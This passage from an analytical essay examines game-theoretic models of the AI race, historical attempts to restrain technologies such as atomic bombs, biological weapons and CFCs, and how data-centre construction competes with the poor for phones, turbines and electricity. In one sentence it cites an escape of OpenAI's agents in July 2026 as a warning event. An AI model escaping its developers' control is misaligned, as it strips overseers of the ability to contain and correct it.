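| Five, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities raises the risk of disaster because a team can see when its rival is close behind. If everyone's capability is known and the leader is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival, the leader will choose a safety level of only 0.3, leaving a 70% chance of disaster, because at any higher level the rival would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. A team that knew nothing about anyone's capability would be less able to tell whether cutting corners could change the result.

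*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies this finding. Research depends partly on luck, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins. Luck makes a small lead less of an advantage, so two states that discover they are close have less reason to abandon their precautions. States that discover they are far apart still compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is safer when all states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless small leads nearly always decide the outcome.

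They cite the Manhattan Project as a case where ignorance did harm. American scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Albert Einstein, who had urged Franklin Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

Inspectors who count a country's chips would reveal both its capability and whether it is complying. Judging by the models, the count seems most dangerous if governments learn that they are closely matched before they have agreed to stop. Once they have agreed, the same information helps them keep the agreement.

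### When racing is always the better choice

In a paper first released in December 2025 and corrected in November 2026, Dasdan gives a computer-checked proof that the only equilibrium in a single round of the AI race is for every racer to accelerate, even though all of them would be better off if they all held back.

The result assumes that each racer does better by accelerating, whatever the others do, which Dasdan calls the dominance property. The theorem follows almost immediately, because if accelerating is always better, every racer will accelerate. The theorem applies to the illustrative states when *C* is 1, but not when *C* is 2.5 or 4.

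Dasdan's argument for the assumption is informal. A developer that accelerates could capture the whole market if its rivals hold back, and one that holds back could go out of business if they accelerate. Both points are plausible for companies selling ordinary products, but neither shows that the gain from accelerating is larger than the added risk of catastrophe. Dasdan counts that risk when arguing that everyone would be better off if all developers held back. If the risk is large enough to make victory worthless, as Dasdan suggests it might be, it may also be large enough to deter a developer from accelerating alone.

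The corrected paper accepts much of this. It says that the race becomes a trust game if no developer gains by abandoning restraint while the others keep to it, and it cites a RAND model that gives a prisoner's dilemma under some assumptions and a trust game under others. Root (2026), also writing for RAND, finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding shared dangers to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Penalties and shared benefits can also change the payoffs, as they did under some earlier treaties.

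Even a prisoner's dilemma needn't end in a race if the players meet repeatedly. Dasdan gives a condition for this. Let *G* be what a player gains in one round by cheating on an agreement, *v* what it loses in each later round if cooperation collapses, *ψ* the chance that others detect the cheating, and *δ* the value today of a dollar in the next round. Threatening to end cooperation for good is enough to prevent cheating if

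*G*/*v* ≤ *ψδ*/(1 − *δ*).

Suppose the illustrative states played the *C* = 1 game every year. This ignores the possibility that a catastrophe might leave nobody to play. A state would gain 0.20 by cheating and lose 0.42 a year if cooperation collapsed. If states value next year's payoff at 90% of the same payoff today, a mutual pause could last as long as the chance of catching a cheat each year was at least slightly above 5%.

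That would make even poor inspections useful, but it assumes that a victim of cheating can still retaliate. This may not be true in a race for superintelligence. If one successful breach could bring permanent dominance, the cheater would not have to fear retaliation in later rounds. The repeated game is a better description if leads are small and temporary, as Arbel and Tokson expect. People who expect a decisive victory therefore have more reason to think an agreement would fail, unless they also expect superintelligence to be so dangerous that cheating would be foolish.

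### Thin ice

In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for Time, the AI researcher Katja Grace argues against calling AI an arms race. Grace points out that one side in an ordinary arms race can at least hope to get ahead and win, but in AI the winner might be the AI itself. A developer that rushed could then lose even if it reached the goal first.

Grace instead compares the AI race to a crowd standing on thin ice. Everyone could reach riches on the far shore by walking carefully. One person realises that running might break the ice and drown them all, but fears that Bob will run anyway, and expects to run more carefully than he would.

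This is a good reply to a careful laboratory that races because it fears a careless one. The careful laboratory's own speed adds to the strain on the ice, and its example may persuade others to run. Grace adds that people can talk, make promises, check that others keep them, and ask governments to step in, so they don't have to accept the game they are in.

The ice analogy is less helpful when people disagree about the danger, because someone who thinks the ice is thick will run whatever the others say. Sharing a danger also hasn't always prevented a race. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads although a war could have destroyed them both. However, building a warhead was much less dangerous than using one, whereas Grace is worried about a technology that could cause a disaster without anyone deciding to attack. Grace claims only that AI "could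 be" the opposite of a race, and lists factors that would decide whether it is, such as how much a slower pace improves safety and how bad it is to come second. The mathematical models are meant to measure much the same factors.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models give every player the same estimate of the danger, but real governments can disagree about it. Suppose that in the illustrative game *C* is 4, but one state thinks each racer adds a 15% risk and the other thinks it is 5%. The first will pause and the second will race, whatever the other does. The more optimistic state then determines how much danger both countries face. If it is wrong, the other's caution will have reduced the risk but not prevented the race.

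Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that fear of losing control has been growing. Their evidence includes a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, a declaration on AI risks signed by 28 countries later that year, and President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so governments haven't moved steadily in one direction. Voter concern in polls is also weak evidence of what a president would do in a crisis with China.

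Many of the models have only two players, and more players usually make restraint harder. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they would expect success to leave them worse off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar problem, in which each firm that speeds up improves its own chance of winning the market but bears only part of the danger it adds.

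Gan's starting figures come from the AI Futures Project. Three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule that set the best pace for the three companies together, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. If two companies were racing instead of three, the chance of catastrophe would be 53%, and if four were racing, it would be 81%.

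One company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. Its rivals only partly match its slowdown, and whether they respond to a small change at all depends on the size of the prize. Safety rules without a speed limit also lose some of their effect. If all three companies had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would race faster and the risk would fall only to 54%. Gan expects the White House accord, which six companies signed, to leave the race at full speed for the same reason.

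These results depend heavily on their inputs. Gan set the strength of competition to make the model reproduce the racing speed it started with, so the model can't show that competition is what drives real companies. The common rule is also unusually attractive because the companies lose little by waiting. Their prize stays the same size, and they discount it at only 3% a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that waits gives up profits that grow over time, so two firms may prefer to race together. An investor who wanted a return within a few years would probably find that model more realistic.

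Finally, the people who make decisions for countries and companies may have interests that differ from those of the organisations they lead. Grace notes that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter to most people, but can matter a great deal to researchers and investors hoping for fame and fortune. Roussel and colleagues make a similar point about American presidents, who face an election every four years and may care more about the next one than about a danger ten years away.

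Private ambition could lead a leader to race even when the country's interest was to pause. A leader might fear catastrophe as much as everyone else but value victory, or a share in it, twice as much as the country does. That leader would treat a *C* of 4 as if it were 2. An agreement that served both countries could therefore fail because it didn't serve the leaders who had to sign it.

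## What happened when earlier technologies were restrained

Models can show when restraint would be in a racer's interest, but the results depend on numbers nobody knows. Attempts to restrain earlier technologies, some successful and some not, offer a different kind of evidence. To compare these attempts with AI, it helps to know who could build the technology, how valuable it was, whether it had a substitute, whether others could detect cheating, and how long the restraint lasted.

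### Technologies that nobody built

Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists technologies that Grace guessed were valuable but that progressed much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. One example is vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, and restraint of this kind can also lead to deaths.

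AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, looks for "resisted technological temptations", cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. Its researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching published work, according to the group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. They have investigated nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The group's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes many others that it calls plausible but has not studied.

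The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has the longest list of candidates for technological restraint. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet version of the internet, and a bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned but nobody built, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The full list has about 160 candidates, though Maas says many need much more analysis.

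Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is. People are more likely to remember weapons that governments built than weapons that governments gave up, and some decisions to stop may have left no public record. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

But a list compiled by looking for restraint will contain very few failures. If governments and companies had tried to restrain 200 technologies, 160 successes would be impressive, but they would not be if the number of attempts were 10,000, and nobody knows the real number. Some of the cases may not be restraint at all. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to American buyers who thought petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring. Electric cars also had a short range, and buying a car that could go further is not an act of restraint.

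AI Impacts has a similar doubt about its own cases. It estimates that cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost only $1–10 billion. But the benefits would be spread across the world, and no company could charge everyone who received them. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this uncertainty about who would profit the biggest reason to doubt that the group's cases show strong resistance to temptation.

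These collections are good evidence that restraint happens, but neither they nor six famous cases can show how likely it is to succeed. Historians do know enough about those six cases to suggest why some attempts lasted and others failed.

### Atomic bombs and missile defences

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. A group of experts that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had proposed that a United Nations agency own the world's uranium and carry out all nuclear work with military uses, because they thought inspections alone would not be enough. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto.

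The order of the steps in Baruch's plan was a serious problem. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and other nuclear resources at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until near the end. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the Americans could have learned Soviet secrets and then walked away, having given up very little. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, banning the bomb first and working out enforcement afterwards. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* calls what followed "a debate in name only", since neither side changed its position. In late December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

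The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 nuclear bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed letting in foreign inspectors. American officials wanted atomic weapons to make up for their shrinking army in Europe. Many of them also expected to keep their monopoly for years, although two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb.

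Stalin probably didn't want an agreement on atomic weapons on any terms, so the failure of the Baruch Plan doesn't prove that great powers can't agree to give up a decisive technology, though people often cite it as proof. Zaidi and Dafoe think a different Soviet leader or less conflict over Europe might have saved the plan, but better policymaking would not have.

The same two countries did better in 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Each had worried that it would need more long-range missiles to overwhelm any defences the other built against them. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each, and they cut this to one site in 1974. Neither country gave up much, and the United States closed its only site within months of activating it in 1975 because it was expensive and offered little protection, according to the Arms Control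 Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*.

The treaty was also fairly easy to check. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that each side could use its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, farther from the Soviet border than the treaty allowed. The Soviet government admitted the violation six years later. Satellites could not see inside laboratories, so both sides understood the ban on developing new systems to apply only once field tests began.

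The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, while neither side badly wanted the missile defences it restricted. It did not stop the race in offensive weapons, and the world's nuclear stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave, because he wanted defences against missile attacks from terrorists and smaller hostile states.

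### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972 and which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

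The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that worked on weapons using diseases such as plague and anthrax. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed infected meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

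AI Impacts cites the Soviet biological weapons program as its best example of a government secretly doing something widely considered wrong. The program also shows the risk of relying on trust to restrain a technology. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. Without inspectors, neither side could prove that it had stopped.

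The Biological Weapons Convention still did some good. The United States and Britain did not restart their offensive programmes, nearly every country has joined, and biological weapons never became standard in modern armies. But members have not managed to add inspections. Their main attempt failed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, partly because it feared inspectors would expose companies' secrets and its own biodefence work.

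### Making it expensive to stay out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe to handle and useful in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs, and they soon agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere. Every UN member eventually joined. The world has since phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the protocol controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

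Scott Barrett attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its trade restrictions. Members could not trade CFCs, or certain products containing them, with countries that stayed out. For example, giving up CFCs might cost a country $50 million a year, while staying out might cost its exporters $1 million a year for each member they couldn't sell to. Staying out would be cheaper when the treaty had 20 members, but joining would be cheaper once it had more than 50, and each country that joined would add to the pressure on the rest. Barrett argues that the threat worked so well that members hardly ever had to carry it out. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to switch.

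The United States had a strong reason to act even without a treaty. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that phasing out CFCs unilaterally would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of well over $1 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. In terms of the earlier models, the danger was great enough for one large country to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

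Scientists detected cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. The illegal factories had done some damage, but ozone loss depends on the total amount of these chemicals in the air, so a few cheats could delay the ozone layer's recovery without undoing the effect of everyone else's cuts.

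### Biologists who stopped

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They were especially worried about putting genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria that might escape. No law required anyone to stop, but researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

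The pause had lasted about seven months. The US National Institutes of Health then made similar precautions a condition of its research grants, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. This was a favourable case for restraint because few laboratories had the skills, most of them depended on public money, and everyone could expect to start again soon. Even so, competition tested the rules. In the race to make human insulin in bacteria, a Harvard team had to take its experiments to a high-security laboratory in Britain. Genentech, the start-up that won, built its insulin gene from chemicals, which the rules did not cover.

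Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A third edited child was born from a pregnancy that had already begun, but seven years after the announcement nobody had confirmed any further births. No global treaty bans the practice, but a 2020 survey by Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited it, and Grace points out that countries have held back without explicitly coordinating. This restraint may be weakening. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a start-up called Preventive had raised $30 million to research embryo editing. Its backers include OpenAI's Sam Altman.

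The latest call for restraint concerns mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things mostly use only one of them. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely from the other form. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss it, as might the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create such bacteria, which they thought would take at least a decade. In 2026 the restraint was still voluntary, no treaty required it, and nobody was known to have made a mirror bacterium. Scientists don't all agree on which steps towards making one should be avoided, because mirror-image proteins could make useful, long-lasting medicines.

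| Case | Who could build it | Value to the builder | Substitute | Could others see cheating? | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs (Baruch Plan, 1946) | The United States, with others a few years behind | Very high | None | Only with intrusive inspections | Never began |
| Missile defences (ABM Treaty, 1972) | The two superpowers | Low at the time | More offensive missiles | Yes, outside laboratories | 30 years |
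| Biological weapons (1972 convention) | Many countries | Uncertain | Nuclear weapons, for a few countries | Rarely | Still in force, but the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| CFCs (Montreal Protocol, 1987) | Chemical companies in many countries | Moderate | Yes, partly because of regulation | Yes, in the air | Still in force |
| Recombinant DNA (1974–75) | A small number of laboratories | Very high | None for many uses | Partly | About seven months |
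| Heritable gene editing (after 2018) | Many laboratories and clinics | Small and slow to arrive | Embryo screening, for most couples | Not reliably | At least seven years |

### Whether substitutes explain the difference

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, argue that restraint is easy when a technology has a good substitute and fails when it brings a quick and overwhelming advantage. Their claim fits several of these cases. The atomic bomb had no substitute, and the Baruch Plan failed. Missile defences offered little, so the superpowers could do without them. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead of editing them, and any advantage a country gained from editing embryos would take decades to appear.

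The biological weapons case fits less well. Nixon could give up biological weapons partly because the United States had nuclear weapons, but the Soviet leaders who cheated on the ban had nuclear weapons too. Having a substitute makes restraint easier but doesn't guarantee it, particularly when nobody can check compliance.

The history of CFCs raises a different problem, because regulation helped produce the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, mostly stopped looking for alternatives around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986, when they seemed likely. Anyone who judged by the available substitutes in 1980 would have concluded that CFCs were hard to restrain. Drago makes a similar point about renewable energy. The lack of a substitute today is therefore weak evidence that a technology can't be restrained, unless there is also reason to think nobody could develop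 one.

Recombinant DNA is the clearest exception among the six. It was enormously valuable, it had no substitute for many kinds of research, and scientists were competing to use it, yet they stopped for some months. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a powerful technology, so the case counts against the claim that competitors will never pause, but not against the claim about permanent restraint.

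Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test of their theory and point out that many countries built them. But Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Only nine countries have the bomb today. Some of the others may have relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection instead, which would be consistent with the theory. That could reasonably explain South Korea's choice, but South Africa had no such ally when it dismantled its six bombs around 1990. It did face fewer threats by then, so the bombs had become less valuable.

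The founders' other examples involve technologies that already existed. Catholic monarchs tried to censor the printing press, Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, and the United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s. In each case a government tried to stop other people from getting or using something they knew was useful. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop an existing one from spreading, because nobody yet has the design or knows how well it will work. Halting more capable AI would mean preventing an invention, so the smuggling of looms out of Britain is a poor guide to whether a halt would succeed, though a better guide to what would happen after a company released a dangerous model.

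The theory holds as a rough rule about lasting restraint, since none of the six cases shows rivals giving up a quick and overwhelming advantage for decades. But its best support is one failed negotiation that had several other reasons to fail. People also can't use the rule to judge whether superintelligence could be restrained until they agree on what advantage it would offer. Grace argues that a machine likely to destroy its makers would offer them none, so the answer again depends on how dangerous the technology is and whether its builders believe it is dangerous.

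### What carries over to AI

Maas lists several factors that helped countries and companies hold back on their own: a long development period with nothing profitable to sell before the final product, a single institution in charge, and public dislike of the technology. The first factor applies to mirror bacteria. But AI companies can sell each system they build on the way to superintelligence, and several are competing to build the next one.

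Private ownership does not by itself prevent governments from restraining AI companies. Private companies made CFCs and obeyed the law, although governments controlled early nuclear technology, as Zaidi and Dafoe note. Commenting on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), the researcher Carl Shulman argued that if the American and Chinese governments believed AI might overthrow them, they could stop their own companies. Each government would need much stronger evidence to stop its companies while the other country was still racing. Shulman considers an agreement between the two countries the harder part.

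Profit is a greater obstacle. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell their replacements. A halt would threaten the main business of OpenAI or Anthropic, although they could still sell existing models and specialised tools. AI Impacts expects companies to capture more of the value of AI than anyone could from geoengineering, so restraint may have been easier in the cases it studied. Its study of nuclear power suggests that limits on sales could still help by reducing what companies learn. Because of regulation and public opposition, companies built fewer plants, learned less from building them, and never brought the cost down as they might have. AI companies would also learn less from customers if they couldn't release their models, but they could still use those models in their own research.

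Trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol could press most countries to join an AI agreement, because few can make advanced chips or frontier models themselves. A country that refused could lose access to both. The threat would be much weaker against the United States or China, since each already has frontier companies and a huge domestic market. For them, the ABM Treaty is a closer precedent, and it ended six months after the United States gave notice that it was withdrawing.

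AI models are easy to copy, which makes cheating harder to contain. A country that stole the design of a CFC factory still had to build the factory, while a stolen AI model can run immediately on any suitable chips. AI Impacts adds that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. It also suggests that AI may leave less room for failure. The harm from CFCs grew with the amount people used, and two nuclear power plants are about twice as worrying as one, but a single very capable AI system might endanger everyone. An agreement as successful as the Montreal Protocol, under which a few factories still operated illegally, might therefore not be good enough.

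Visible harm can strengthen restraint. AI Impacts found that opponents of nuclear power and risky medical trials were still citing disasters and scandals from decades earlier. The ozone hole also helped negotiators. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a much smaller warning. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the public had seen what atomic bombs did to cities before the Baruch negotiations began, but people may have to make rules for later technologies without such a demonstration. Still, the Baruch negotiations failed even after Hiroshima, and the biologists who met at Asilomar acted before anyone was hurt.

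Mechanize's Matthew Barnett argued in another comment on Sharpe's essay that AI isn't an ordinary collective action problem, because a catastrophe would also kill the people who caused it. On this view, companies race mainly because they disagree about how great the danger is. Disagreement clearly matters. Stalin, for example, doesn't seem to have been much afraid of a nuclear arms race. But two companies that agreed exactly about the danger could still race because, as in Gan's model, each bears only part of the danger it adds.

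Shared danger worked best as a reason for restraint among the biologists, because the people who were worried were also doing the experiments. Some of those building AI are worried too, including Amodei and the employees who signed the July letter. But Berg and his colleagues could stop for seven months and return to much the same work, whereas an AI company that stopped alone for that long could lose its customers and its lead.

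## Whether AI construction takes supplies from basic needs

AI companies keep building data centres while governments argue about restraint. These companies can compete with poor people for turbines, chips and loans, even though investors who gave up on AI probably wouldn't pay for food or village power lines instead. Economists call it crowding out when one buyer's demand makes a resource more expensive or unavailable for others.

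The evidence that AI construction crowds out people who lack basics is strongest for cheap phones, followed by power equipment, electricity, borrowing costs, and finally water and land. This order reflects how well the evidence connects AI to people in need, so the largest possible harms may be further down the list.

### Memory chips and cheap phones

Every phone needs memory chips, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of them. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory. A factory that makes one more gigabyte of it for a data centre therefore makes about three fewer gigabytes of ordinary memory for phones and laptops. New factories take years to build, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* forecasts that the shortage of high-bandwidth memory will last until at least the end of 2027.

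The market research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and long-term supply agreements now take about half of available memory capacity. It expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29%, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). It also expects sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

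When memory prices rise, cheap phones go up by a larger percentage than expensive ones because memory makes up a larger share of their cost. Suppose the memory costs $25 in a phone that sells for $120, and $60 in one that sells for $1,000. If memory doubles in price and the makers pass on the whole increase, the cheap phone goes up by 21% and the expensive one by 6%.

IDC's forecast doesn't mean that 353 million people will go without a phone. Companies shipped about 1.26 billion smartphones in 2025, and IDC expects shipments to fall by about 14%, or roughly 175 million, in 2026 and to fall again in 2027. Many phones that would have cost less than $200 will probably still be on sale, but for more than that. People can also keep their old phones longer. Cheap phones may return, too, because memory makers have built too many factories after past shortages, as they did before prices collapsed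 in 2022.

In the meantime, higher phone prices matter to farmers because many of them use their phones for banking and advice. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money service, had lifted about 194,000 households out of poverty. M-Pesa, the monsoon texts that India sends to farmers and the calls from the Ama Krushi advice service all work on basic phones without an internet connection. Basic phones contain very little memory, so the shortage should affect them less. But farmers need a smartphone to photograph a diseased leaf for the Nuru app or to use most chatbots, so the companies building AI may be making it harder for poor farmers to use AI.

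### Turbines and transformers

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. Gas turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. By the end of that year, GE Vernova had sold most of the turbines it could deliver through 2028, and some buyers of large models faced waits of five years or more. NextEra, a large American power company, said in 2025 that the cost of building a gas plant had roughly tripled since 2022.

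AI companies compete for turbines with utilities, which want them to replace coal plants and meet other new demand. A data centre that makes its own power needs an unusual number of turbines because, without a grid to fall back on, it must have spares for breakdowns and sudden jumps in demand. The IEA calculates that such a site needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses, so a 100-megawatt data centre needs 130–170 megawatts of generators. The agency expects gas plants at data centres to supply 15–27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. Only about a fifth of the American projects had begun clearing land or building.

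Large AI sites are projected to need about twice the renewable generating capacity of all low-income countries combined. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA has counted 93 of these sites, with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts. Low-income countries have 33.6 watts of renewable generating capacity per person, according to the World Bank's *Tracking SDG7* (2026), or about 24 gigawatts for roughly 700 million people.

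Utilities in poor countries are also at a disadvantage when they have to queue for turbines. Turbine makers ask for large deposits to reserve a delivery date, which Microsoft can easily pay but an indebted state utility often can't. In October 2025 the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, an American think tank, warned that the turbine shortage threatened gas plants planned in Vietnam and the Philippines. This warning is weaker evidence than a documented case of a plant losing its turbines to a data centre. Most homes in both countries already have electricity, so a delay would be more likely to cause power cuts or more coal burning than to leave villages unconnected.

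Transformers, which raise or lower voltage, are scarce too. In early 2025 the IEA found that buyers were waiting up to four years for large ones, and that prices had risen about 75% since 2019. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reports that supplies of both turbines and transformers tightened further over the following year.

Much of the price rise came before the AI boom, when utilities were replacing old grids, developers were building wind and solar farms, and copper and steel were becoming more expensive. Village power lines also use small transformers, which many more factories can make. As a rough illustration, if transformers account for a tenth of the average $410 cost of connecting a home, a 75% price rise would add about $31 to each connection, and AI would be responsible for only part of it. A programme with a fixed budget could then connect 7% fewer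 homes. But the World Bank attributes slow progress mainly to connection fees, the cost of wiring a house, and a lack of finance.

The shortage may also ease. GE Vernova is expanding its factories, though turbine makers are cautious because they lost a lot of money when demand collapsed in the late 2010s.

### How much electricity the unconnected would need

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts the world's total at 28,600 terawatt-hours, so data centres accounted for about 1.7%. In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 if governments follow their stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Earlier in the year it had projected 950.

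Some past forecasts were much too high. IFPRI, for example, cited an estimate that data centres could pass 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2026.

The 655 million people without electricity make up 131 million households, assuming five people in each. If each household used 250 kilowatt-hours a year, together they would need about 33 terawatt-hours a year, which data centres used in 25 days in 2025.

The number of people and the household size are reasonable, but the 250 kilowatt-hours, an IEA minimum for rural homes, is very low. The minimum for urban homes is 500, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Modern Energy Minimum* (2020), which says the IEA threshold is closer to an "extreme energy poverty line" than a development target. The IEA's *Defining energy access* describes a more useful supply, enough to run four light bulbs, a fridge, a fan, a television and a phone charger for part of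 each day. That takes 420 kilowatt-hours a year with efficient appliances and 1,250 with standard ones.

People also need electricity outside the home, for irrigation pumps, mills, clinics and jobs. Axios' *New report pushes UN to rethink electricity goals in developing nations* (2021) describes an analysis that links 1,000 kilowatt-hours per person to an average income of about $2,500 a year.

| Level of supply | Kilowatt-hours per household a year | Total for 655 million people | Compared with data centres in 2025 |
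|---|---|---|---|
| Rural minimum for everyone | 250 | 33 TWh | 7% |
| Rural and urban minimums | 250 or 500 | 38 TWh | 8% |
| Fridge, fan, television and lights, efficient | 420 | 55 TWh | 11% |
| The same with standard appliances | 1,250 | 164 TWh | 34% |
| Homes and the wider economy | 5,000 | 655 TWh | 135% |

The second row assumes that about 113 million of the people without power live in African cities and the rest live in rural areas. The last row shows how much the comparison depends on what counts as access. Supplying a bare minimum to everyone without power would take a small fraction of the electricity data centres use, but supplying enough for a modest modern economy would take more than data centres use in total.

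Even with better inputs, the comparison is misleading, because electricity saved by shutting down data centres in Virginia can't be sent to homes in Niger. The world also has enough ways to generate another 33 terawatt-hours. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will grow by about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, or about 33 every 12 days. People without power lack local generators, wires to their homes and money to pay for both. About 80% of the shortfall is in 22 countries, according to SEforALL, which projects that 644 million people will still have no electricity in 2030.

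### Gas that crosses borders

Unlike most electricity, fuel can be shipped overseas. The United States is the world's largest exporter of liquefied natural gas. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports an IEA projection that gas will supply about 60% of the electricity used by US data centres in 2030. Exporters can't sell gas burned in Texas to Bangladesh or Pakistan, where it runs power stations. Gas is also the main raw material for nitrogen fertiliser, so a higher gas price can make food more expensive.

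The effect is probably small so far. Data centres are expected to add about 515 terawatt-hours of annual electricity demand between 2025 and 2030. An efficient gas plant generates about 5 terawatt-hours from a billion cubic metres of gas, so if gas supplied half of the new demand, it would take around 50 billion cubic metres a year, or a little over 1% of world consumption. Half is a high estimate, because Chinese data centres rely heavily on coal and European ones on renewables.

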